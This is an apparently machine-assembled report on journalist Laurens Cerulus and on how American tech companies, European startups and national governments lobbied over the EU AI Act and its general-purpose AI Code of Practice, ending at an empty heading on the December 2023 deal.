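# Laurens Cerulus on Big Tech and Member-State Lobbying over the EU AI Act

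## Who is Laurens Cerulus, and what has Cerulus written about lobbying on AI rules?

Laurens Cerulus is a Belgian journalist at Politico Europe, a Brussels news organisation that covers EU politics and lawmaking. He came to technology policy through cybersecurity, and much of his reporting is about security and rivalry between states over technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. American technology companies, European startups and national governments all lobbied over its contents while the EU institutions were negotiating it, and again over the amendments the European Commission proposed in late 2025.

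No known article by Cerulus covers Big Tech or member-state lobbying over the EU AI Act. He co-wrote one article on AI in April 2026, about the views of the head of the French AI company Mistral. Before that, he had reported on Brussels lobbying in general and on several attempts by European governments and companies to depend less on foreign technology.

### Career

Cerulus was born in Leuven and studied journalism at City University London, according to a 2018 biography published by CYBERSEC Forum, a cybersecurity conference. He also holds master's degrees in history and international politics. He spent his first years in Brussels as a reporter and community manager at EurActiv, a news site on EU affairs. His earliest articles listed in European Sources Online, a Cardiff University catalogue, date from September to November 2013. They cover a row involving a Flemish member of the European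 Parliament that revealed tensions in the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, a campaign on youth unemployment, and a change of leader in the main centre-right party. Another listed article, from August 2014, covers fears that a Spanish law would lead to an EU-wide "Google tax".

Cerulus joined Politico in April 2015 as a web producer, working on multimedia and data journalism, and later covered cybersecurity, privacy and data protection. He then became a senior policy reporter whose beat included the geopolitics of technology. Politico made him global cybersecurity correspondent in September 2021 (Ahmed, *Politico Europe names Cerulus global cybersecurity correspondent*, 2021) and promoted him to cybersecurity editor six months later (Ahmed, *Cerulus appointed cybersecurity editor at Politico Europe*, 2022). No announcement of a later post has surfaced. The April 2026 byline shows that he was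 still writing for Politico, but does not give his title.

Cerulus's promotion in 2022 makes it harder to judge him by his bylines, because editors assign stories, question reporters about their sources and rewrite their copy, usually without credit. He may have edited articles about the AI Act that carry other people's names, but nothing public credits him with any, so they count as the work of the people who signed them. A news story about what a lobbyist or chief executive wants does not show what its reporter thinks, and no opinion piece by Cerulus on the Act has surfaced.

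### Politico Europe

Politico Europe began in 2015 as a joint venture between the American news company Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer, and took over a Brussels paper, European Voice. Axel Springer bought the whole of Politico in 2021 and still owns it. Some of the journalism is free, and the rest goes to subscribers of POLITICO Pro, which the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Media Partnership* page describes as a premium service for organisations that need to follow policy as it happens.

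Paid coverage is a central part of the business. A journalist who lived through the takeover recalled in Inside Story, an Australian magazine, that freely available political stories were meant to set the agenda, while the paywalled policy sections "would be doing the heavy lifting". Companies that stand to gain or lose money from a bill are natural customers for that coverage. Because it is paywalled, a search without a subscription can miss a short item on, say, one afternoon's negotiations over the AI Act. The lack of any such article by Cerulus is therefore good evidence that he was not a prominent reporter on the subject, but weaker evidence that he never covered it.

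### The law that the lobbyists wanted to change

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a short list of practices at the highest level, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The second level covers high-risk systems, for example in hiring or medical devices, whose makers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The third level requires openness, so that people can tell when they are talking to a chatbot. The fourth level covers everything else, including spam filters, and carries almost no new duties.

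General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, so they have no single use to rank by risk. The Act sets separate duties for their makers, who must document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). The maker can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, so the right threshold is open to dispute.

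Three EU institutions make a law like the AI Act. The Commission proposes it, as it did with the AI Act in April 2021. Parliament, which is directly elected, and the Council, where national governments negotiate and vote, each adopt a position. Their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues, and both Parliament and the Council must approve the result. A company that fails to persuade the Commission can still lobby members of Parliament or its own government.

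The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded?* (2026), the Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Council and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The article Cerulus co-wrote on Mistral came out a month earlier.

### Reporting on lobbyists and on technological dependence, 2015–2021

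Cerulus's most direct work on lobbying is also among his earliest at Politico. European Sources Online credits him with two pieces published on 14 October 2015. One, written with James Panichi, covered the energy industry's lobbying ahead of decisions on energy and climate policy. The other, Politico's *Lobbyists in Brussels* (2015), was an interactive map by the research firm FASresearch showing who was meeting whom.

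The map drew on the meetings that commissioners and their personal staff publicly disclose, and on the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare what they spend on lobbying. It gave weight to repeated meetings between the same two parties, on the assumption that these indicate stronger pressure than a single meeting. People appeared larger the more lobbying meetings they had attended. An organisation's size also depended on its annual lobbying budget. Readers could filter by topics such as copyright and climate, and see which organisations attended meetings together.

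This is a sensible way to find out who has access. It can't show who got what they wanted, and it leaves out Parliament, the Council and every Commission official below the top tier. It would miss much of the lobbying on a law like the AI Act, where companies also worked through national governments.

By 2021 Cerulus was covering security, and his industry stories on that beat were about dependence on foreign suppliers. The best known concerns Gaia-X, a project to build a European cloud out of common technical standards. According to Techzine's *Infighting threatens the future of Europe’s Gaia-X Project*, French and German ministers had launched it with some fanfare as an alternative to Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba. In October 2021 Cerulus and Clothilde Goujard reported in Politico that it was stuck. They found, as DatacenterDynamics summarised it, that corporate members were fighting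 each other and disagreed about the project's purpose, and that a bloated bureaucracy was holding up decisions. One industry official close to the work called it a "mess".

Later events bore the story out. Computer Weekly reported that Scaleway, a French cloud company and one of the 22 founding members, had left the project, although more than 300 other organisations had joined by then. Francesco Bonfiglio, a former chief executive of the Gaia-X association, told the AI Now Institute, a US research group, that after five years members were still locked in bitter disputes and Europe's share of the cloud market had fallen. The project was supposed to reduce the dominance of Microsoft and Amazon, but both companies were members, which made that harder.

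Cerulus also covered that year's dispute over a European chip foundry. The Commission wanted factories in the EU to make chips at the 2-nanometre scale, the most advanced generation then planned, by 2030. Demand for the chips was uncertain. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, called the plan futile and warned that it could waste billions of euros of public and private money because the foundry lacked a business case. A third story in 2021 covered telecom operators' support for Open RAN, a design that lets them combine mobile network equipment from different makers instead of buying a whole system from one.

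None of this reporting is about AI rules, but it involves the same dispute over how much Europe should pay or put up with to rely less on foreign companies, and which European companies would profit. Mistral has a firm position on this.

### The article on Mistral, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Politico published *Europe needs to control AI for defense, top industry exec says* (Haeck and Cerulus, 2026). The headline reports the view of Arthur Mensch, co-founder and chief executive of Mistral AI, which makes general-purpose models and had already lobbied over the AI Act in 2023. Pieter Haeck is the AI specialist of the pair. HumanX, a technology conference, introduces him as a senior technology reporter at Politico Europe who focuses on AI and other emerging technologies. Defence is closer to Cerulus's field.

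Mensch was in Brussels that day to present a policy paper, *European AI: a playbook to own it*. The Mistral AI paper argues that more than 80% of Europe's digital infrastructure relies on suppliers from outside the EU, which exposes users to foreign laws and to disruption they cannot control. In *Public procurement critical for the ‘survival’ of European tech, Mistral CEO says*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported Mensch's view that governments should buy from European technology firms because the spending would pay for research and strengthen Europe's autonomy, including in defence. Otherwise, Mensch warned, Europe risked becoming a vassal state.

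Mensch has made the military argument more bluntly elsewhere. When reporters asked him about Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI, he replied that Europe's adversaries were already using the technology and that "we do need to have our own capabilities", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem*.

Mistral would profit greatly if governments agreed to the playbook's proposal to give "European-controlled" companies preference in public tenders. To qualify, a bidder must have its seat in the EU, be controlled by Europeans with no outsider holding decisive influence, and have a material part of its staff, research or production in the EU. An American company would fail the control requirement even if it employed many engineers in Paris. Public buyers could go outside Europe only where no suitable European product exists, where an urgent public interest demands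 it, or where systems have to work together. The paper puts the whole public procurement market at €2 trillion a year.

Mistral sells computing capacity as well as models, and the playbook includes a measure for this, with separate purchasing criteria for European infrastructure. Mensch told members of parliament that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion to build and could bring in about $20 billion a year, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine. He thought Europe would need nearly 400 gigawatts. Mistral, which started in April 2023, had about 1,000 staff and was aiming for revenue of €1 billion.

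The argument can be right even if it serves a commercial interest. A government that runs its armed forces on a foreign supplier's software does take a risk, and some company has to provide the domestic alternative. But the defence case supports much less than the playbook proposes. The preference would cover water, health, transport, media and finance as well as defence. The criteria for computing infrastructure would apply first to public-sector contracts in general, and only later to defence, healthcare and energy. If the design were based on military need, one would expect defence to come first.

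In *Can Europe have its AI moment?*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2026) praised the playbook as concrete but faulted it on financing. They called capital "the elephant in the room" and noted that European startups had attracted only 5.13% of the world's venture funding in 2025. The playbook does propose some financing measures, such as a label for investment funds that back AI and looser rules for AI investments by insurers and pension funds, but they are modest next to Mensch's estimate of what Europe must build.

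The defence argument also has little to do with the AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral's requests about the Act appear elsewhere in the playbook, under simplification. The company wants new digital rules to apply only once the standards and guidelines that explain them are available. It also wants the EU to define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models and to let developers of these models into regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

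One of its proposals would add regulation. AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million would have to submit independently verified environmental assessments before they could win public contracts, and the results would go into the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires. The threshold would exempt most startups, but the rule would apply to every large American competitor, and to Mistral if it meets its revenue target.

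## How did US companies and OpenAI try to shape the rules?

The big American companies started lobbying while the EU institutions were still drafting the AI Act, years before Mistral asked for changes to the law in its 2026 playbook, when the Act was already in force. Much of what the American companies wanted was for the Act to put its duties on whoever uses a model for a high-risk purpose and to require little of the company that built the model.

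### Builders and users

Microsoft told the Commission at a meeting in March 2023 that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published during the trilogues in late 2023, draws on the minutes of that meeting. The group campaigns against corporate influence over EU policy, and its conclusions need to be read with that in mind, but it publishes many of the documents it relies on.

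There is a good case for Microsoft's position. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients knows who the patients are, how far its staff trust the output and what harm a mistake would do, while the model's maker knows none of this. If the model itself counted as high-risk, the maker would have to complete the same paperwork whether customers used it for triage or for rewriting emails. Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, made a similar objection in 2023 when two colleagues proposed high-risk status for systems like ChatGPT, saying it would put many harmless activities in the high-risk category.

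The reply is that some faults arise in training, where only the builder can fix them. Suppose a model has learned to rate women's CVs lower. An employer who rents access to the model might notice odd results, but can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. If a thousand employers used it, each would have to test for the same fault. They would also depend on the builder for information. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that builders rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power and deployment.

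Google argued in October 2023 that special duties for the most advanced models were like regulating the details of how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it. The comparison is odd coming from a model builder, because car makers, not drivers, have to get their cars through crash tests before selling them. It is sensible to split the duties according to who can carry them out, and the adopted Act roughly does this, with one set of rules for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models.

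### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, drew on records that TIME obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. The records start in June 2022, when three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's note, the employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI had not said what good regulation would look like.

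Three months later, OpenAI was more specific in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but conceded that customers could use the model, which preceded ChatGPT, for high-risk purposes. Three of the requests in the paper match wording that later appeared in Parliament's text.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
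| --- | --- |
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No default high-risk status, and a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work | No such amendment |
| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that have no material effect on human decisions |

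OpenAI also wanted to update its systems quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, read the white paper for TIME and concluded that "they got what they asked for." OpenAI told the magazine that policymakers had asked for its comments in 2022, that the Act had changed a lot since, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

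Perrigo overstated the status of the document of 14 June 2023 by calling it the final text of the law, although the same article said that more negotiations would follow. Parliament adopted its negotiating position for the trilogues that day, and the Council had a different text.

The order of events also makes it hard to credit the white paper with the result, because lawmakers twice moved towards the outcome OpenAI feared after OpenAI had made its case. Council officials received the paper in September 2022. Late that year, the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out how. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further and proposed high-risk status for systems that write complex text without human oversight. Parliament changed course only that spring. By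 then, Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce were also lobbying its members, and members on the right had objected for their own reasons.

The white paper embarrassed OpenAI mostly because of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying in public. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew. Someone can, without contradiction, want licences for very powerful systems and think GPT-3 was not one of them. But OpenAI also cited its own safeguards as a reason to spare its products, and a company can drop safeguards it adopted voluntarily. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate".

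### Meetings and amendments in 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory measured access by counting declared meetings, a method similar to that used for the 2015 map of Brussels lobbyists. For Parliament, it searched Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, for meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI and sorted the visitors by type. Members had declared 277 such meetings in 2023 by mid-October. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth were with civil society. Senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The 86% in Corporate Europe Observatory's press release is industry's share of these Commission meetings.

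The 86% figure covers all industry, including European companies and trade associations, so it overstates Big Tech's share. The firms that a law regulates are also likely to ask for more meetings than anyone else. Still, Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their personal staff, nearly as many as all civil society organisations combined. The group's budget figures are less useful because they cover lobbying on every subject. They show the technology sector's spending on EU lobbying rising from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023.

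Members of Parliament declared 67 lobbying meetings in March 2023, the busiest month of the year and the month of the high-risk proposal. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, just after Parliament had settled its position and the trilogues could begin. Lobbyists evidently thought the Commission could influence the result, although its official role in trilogues is to mediate.

Papers released by the Swedish government show what the companies wanted at that stage. Meta sent national governments 134 pages of amendments, laid out in four columns like the negotiators' own working document. The first three columns gave the Commission, Parliament and Council versions of each provision, and the fourth, where the negotiators would write their draft agreement, held "Meta's suggestion", with reasons. A hurried official could paste such a text into a draft, and few charities could afford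 to produce one. Microsoft was also well informed. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, it urged negotiators to regulate only the most capable foundation models, four days before the press reported that the negotiators were considering special rules for that group.

The lobbying had mixed results. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Microsoft wanted to limit the transparency rules to images, audio and video, and Google to deepfakes, which would have exempted most chatbots. Google also asked negotiators to reject the stricter tier for the most advanced models. The companies lost on all these points. The adopted Act kept the training-data summary, the transparency rules for chatbots and the extra duties for models with systemic risk. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory in February 2023, had said the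 companies got their way because Parliament and the Council had put off the question of general-purpose AI. That was premature, as Parliament's negotiators took the question up again a month later.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

The companies had more success with the rules on high-risk systems. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, any system used in a listed area, such as employment, education or critical infrastructure, was automatically high-risk. Uber complained that this covered every AI system used in employment, with no case-by-case assessment. Spotify, a Swedish company, was also unhappy with the categories.

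Parliament's version let a provider opt out by notifying the authorities that its system posed no significant risk of harm. Microsoft supported the opt-out but opposed the notification requirement, arguing that authorities lacked the staff to handle it. It proposed that companies keep the assessment and show it on request. During the trilogues, the Commission suggested three conditions under which a system would pose no significant risk, and left providers to judge whether their systems met them. The negotiators agreed to this in principle in late October 2023, and the adopted Act lets providers make that judgement.

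Some filter makes sense, because software that drafts exam questions for a teacher should not face the same rules as software that marks the exam, and regulators can't inspect every product before it goes on sale. But a provider saves money by deciding that the stricter rules don't apply to its product. Parliament's own legal service warned that the compromise left producers "wide room" to decide for themselves, and more than a hundred civil society organisations called it a dangerous loophole. The harm will depend on how often authorities check these decisions and what they do about bad ones.

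Even providers that accept the high-risk label mostly assess their own compliance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the Act requires outside assessment only for biometric identification.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the argument over general-purpose models moved from the Act to a voluntary code. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this happened because legislators had added these models late and left the provisions vague, and the usual process for writing technical standards was too slow to fill the gap in time. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, to draft a Code of Practice. About 1,000 participants could comment.

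Model makers had much better access to the drafting than other organisations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, they got their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through a voting tool and could respond in meetings only with emojis. Civil society got its own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

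The technology lobby group CCIA answered that model makers were the main subjects of the code but only 5% of the participants. Haeck (2025) reported this for Politico in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, a year before writing about Mistral with Cerulus. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson denying any "structural favouring". The 5% figure proves little if those participants could talk to the drafters separately. But model makers know the most about how to test their models, and drafters who never met them alone would have written a worse code. The organisers also promised to circulate the minutes and didn't, which is harder to excuse.

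The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft named one of them, Wavestone, a partner of the year in late 2024, when the firm was already working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took this to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read.

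In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked national governments to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that makers must assess to an optional list. The third draft, in March 2025, made that change and weakened the copyright chapter. Makers had been expected to carry out due diligence on datasets they got from others, but now had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" instead.

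Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, about changes to the draft voluntary code. Meyer (2025), in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, published their letter and traced the changes. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, the second referred to large-scale manipulation, and the third made risks to democracy and fundamental rights a matter "for potential consideration". The lawmakers' legal argument was strong, because the Act defines systemic risk to include effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and a voluntary code cannot narrow a law. After meeting with the AI Office, Benifei, the first signatory, was hopeful that the drafters would reverse the changes.

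In late April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that several elements of the code of practice were "not found in the AI Act", an objection Meta and Google had been making for months. The Commission then missed its legal deadline of 2 May for the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, attributed the delay to the need to match the code to separate guidelines and to win over the major AI companies amid US pressure. CCIA blamed months of debate on proposals outside the Act's scope. An AI Office official told Kroet (2025) that American companies did not seem to have changed their attitude since Donald Trump took office.

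The companies' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign the code, which was voluntary, and a code that no major company signed would have humiliated the Commission. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued that some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by Big Tech signatures, which invited companies to threaten not to sign. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. They also said that a few leading American companies had seen the latest version of the code, while other participants had not. Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, co-written by a participant from the Future of Life Institute, described two months of relentless work by the experts and the AI Office to meet industry's concerns.

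The Commission published the final code in July 2025, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The code still requires a lot of the companies that sign, as *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) details. Makers of models with systemic risk must write a safety framework and keep it up to date, set criteria for how much risk they will accept, and release a model only if it meets them. They must also protect each model against attack throughout its life and report on their tests and any external reviews of it. The final code also kept the copyright chapter, including a ban on circumventing technical protections.

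Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta had announced its refusal in February, before the third draft was written, so the later concessions did not change its decision. They may have helped persuade Google, which had cast doubt on taking part but then signed. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* also lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

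### Did the lobbying change the rules?

The best evidence that lobbying directly changed the code is the edit on discrimination. Two companies requested it in the same words, and it appeared in the next draft. But the second draft had already created an optional list of risks, and the Commission had political reasons to go easier on the industry. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Her promise was part of a wider turn towards deregulation that led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in June 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). However, Meta and Google had criticised the code a week before Virkkunen spoke, so the political turn can't be treated as a separate cause. Settling the question would require the drafters' own record of why they moved discrimination to the optional list.

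Scholars who write about regulatory capture, where an industry comes to steer the rules meant to restrain it, mostly use other kinds of evidence. Oleart and Flores Moleón closely read the AI Act, the Code of Practice and a set of ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, coding passages for such things as who is responsible for safety and whether AI appears as a problem or a solution. They found that the Act and the code treat AI's risks as technical matters to manage in cooperation with industry, whereas the 2019 guidelines had warned against reducing ethics to a checklist. In their view, the code helps to turn companies into "co-stewards" of their own regulation. This is a fair description of the code, but the texts alone don't show whether lobbying produced it, because officials could have reached the same outlook on their own.

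In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report and covers several countries.

A master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake's *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), offers a rival explanation. Lake studied 326 position papers that companies, charities, universities and public bodies had submitted to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. He used fixed rules to tag sentences by theme, such as innovation or fundamental rights, and grouped the papers into six coalitions with similar emphases. He then calculated how closely each coalition's mix of themes matched the Commission's 2020 policy paper and the final Act. Between the two documents,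 the match fell least for the coalition concerned with technical governance, meaning standards, oversight and risk assessment. The industry-oriented coalition had one of the largest drops, and the rights-oriented one came in between. Lake concludes that EU institutions filter ideas by form. Because a law has to consist of enforceable duties, he argues, proposals already written that way survive regardless of who makes them, while broad visions are dropped.

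The finding is evidence against the simple idea that the richest lobby wins, but it shows little else. Any regulation is full of governance language, so papers about governance were bound to resemble it more. Companies were also prominent in the coalition that did best, so a loss for the "industry-oriented" coalition was not a loss for companies in general. The papers date from 2020, before OpenAI's white paper and ChatGPT. The method also measures how much attention a text gives to each theme, so it would barely detect a short exemption such as the one that lets providers decide whether their systems are high-risk. Lake acknowledges that he did not observe the negotiations and can't show what caused the pattern.

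Filtering and lobbying can happen together. If EU institutions favour proposals that arrive as workable legal text, such as Meta's 134 pages, they favour whoever can pay people to write it. The companies had more success when they proposed narrow rules that officials could defend as practical, such as the exemption for minor uses, than when they asked lawmakers to drop a whole subject, such as copyright.

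## How did European startups and national governments change the negotiations?

In the second half of 2023, the most effective opposition to rules for general-purpose models came from inside Europe. Two startups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, wanted the AI Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. The governments of France, Germany and Italy adopted that position in November, when negotiators had nearly agreed on a different approach, and for a few weeks it looked as though the whole law might fail.

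### Two startups with friends in government

Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 placed duties on the maker of every "foundation model", then the term for a general-purpose model. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, describes these duties. Makers had to show by testing and analysis that they had found and reduced the risks, train only on data that met governance standards, and write extensive documentation for firms building on the model. Makers of models that generate text or images also had to disclose copyrighted training material and label the output. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, were not exempt.

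Mistral was two months old at the time. By the end of June, executives from about 150 European companies had signed an open letter claiming that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". One of the letter's three initiators was Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who had been France's digital minister until May 2022. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels with O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. He held shares in Mistral through his consulting firm and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the chair of a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026).

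Corporate Europe Observatory's (2024) "Trojan horses" report on the two startups emphasized O's change of mind. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules from America's. The bill had changed since then, so his reversal is less contradictory than it looks. But his own government had already accepted some rules for general-purpose systems. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, and its drafts made suppliers of these systems share responsibility with firms that built high-risk products on them, according to Haziyev (2025), in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna.

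Mistral had 22 employees but remarkable access to policymakers. It met Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, within about three months of its founding. O and Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, sat on a committee that advised the French prime minister on generative AI. Representatives of Mistral and another startup, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next.

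In Germany, Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg as a guest and met the entire government. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications rather than models. It spent only €30,001 to €40,000 on lobbying in 2023, and its lobbying staff amounted to about a third of one full-time job, according to the Bundestag lobby register (2025).

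German ministers had their own reasons to listen to lobbyists. An internal economy ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of all the media coverage. On the other side, KIRA, a small German nonprofit concerned with AI risks, lobbied for the law to cover general-purpose AI, according to its *AI Act* (2024) entry in the Bundestag lobby register.

### The three governments change course

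Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated on its behalf. In October, Spain proposed a stricter tier of rules for the most capable foundation models, with security tests before release and outside audits afterwards. Negotiators had agreed on a tiered approach in a trilogue, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*.

On 30 October, the economy ministers of Germany, France and Italy met in Rome with industry representatives. In the joint statement, the German minister, Robert Habeck, said that "we need an innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI" (Italian Embassy in Paris, *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*). Corporate Europe Observatory thought he sounded like a tech spokesperson. His full statement is more moderate, since he also wanted rules "where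 specific risks arise in application". He worried that Europe would fail to develop its own AI and use it across the economy.

Ten days later, in a Council working group, the three governments rejected any binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called it a U-turn. Parliament's officials walked out of the talks, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

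Italy, France and Germany then set out their position in a two-page paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could create them after an observation period and an impact assessment if makers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the problem.

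The governments argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", that the proposed rules for models were untested, and that unnecessary paperwork would keep European companies from competing. They also opposed a two-tier system. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones. That is a reasonable worry about a safety label, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the rules were a burden.

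In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch argued against regulating models by comparing a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, he said, but governments ban the malware, not the language. The comparison fails because a model, unlike C, comes with behaviour it learned in training, which can include a tendency to rate some people's CVs above others.

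Axel Voss rejected the proposal outright. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). His objection carries some weight because Voss, a German conservative, did not favor heavy regulation and had opposed high-risk status for ChatGPT earlier that year.

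The researcher Jascha Bareis argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that the three governments' proposal would shift the cost of compliance and liability from a few model makers to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models. This is the best argument against the proposal, because most European companies are customers of model makers. Bareis overstated his case by saying there would be no outside check and no way to impose sanctions, as the governments' paper allowed for both, although weakly. A group of AI experts also wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

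### Why three states could threaten the law

The Council adopts a law like the AI Act by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 member states must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can block a law if they include at least four states and represent more than 35% of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

In 2023 the EU had about 448 million people, so a blocking minority had to represent more than 157 million. Germany had about 84 million, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, for a total of 211 million, or 47% of the EU population. That was well over the threshold, but a blocking minority also required a fourth state. Any other member state would have been enough, even Malta, with about half a million people. France and Germany alone had 152 million, or 34%, and without Italy would have needed at least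 two more states with a combined population of about 5 million.

So the three governments could not formally block the Act on their own, but they were very close to being able to, and Spain could hardly sign a deal with Parliament without knowing whether a fourth government would join them. The timing also helped them, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and a delay of a few months could have left the bill to a new Parliament and a new Commission.

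### The December deal

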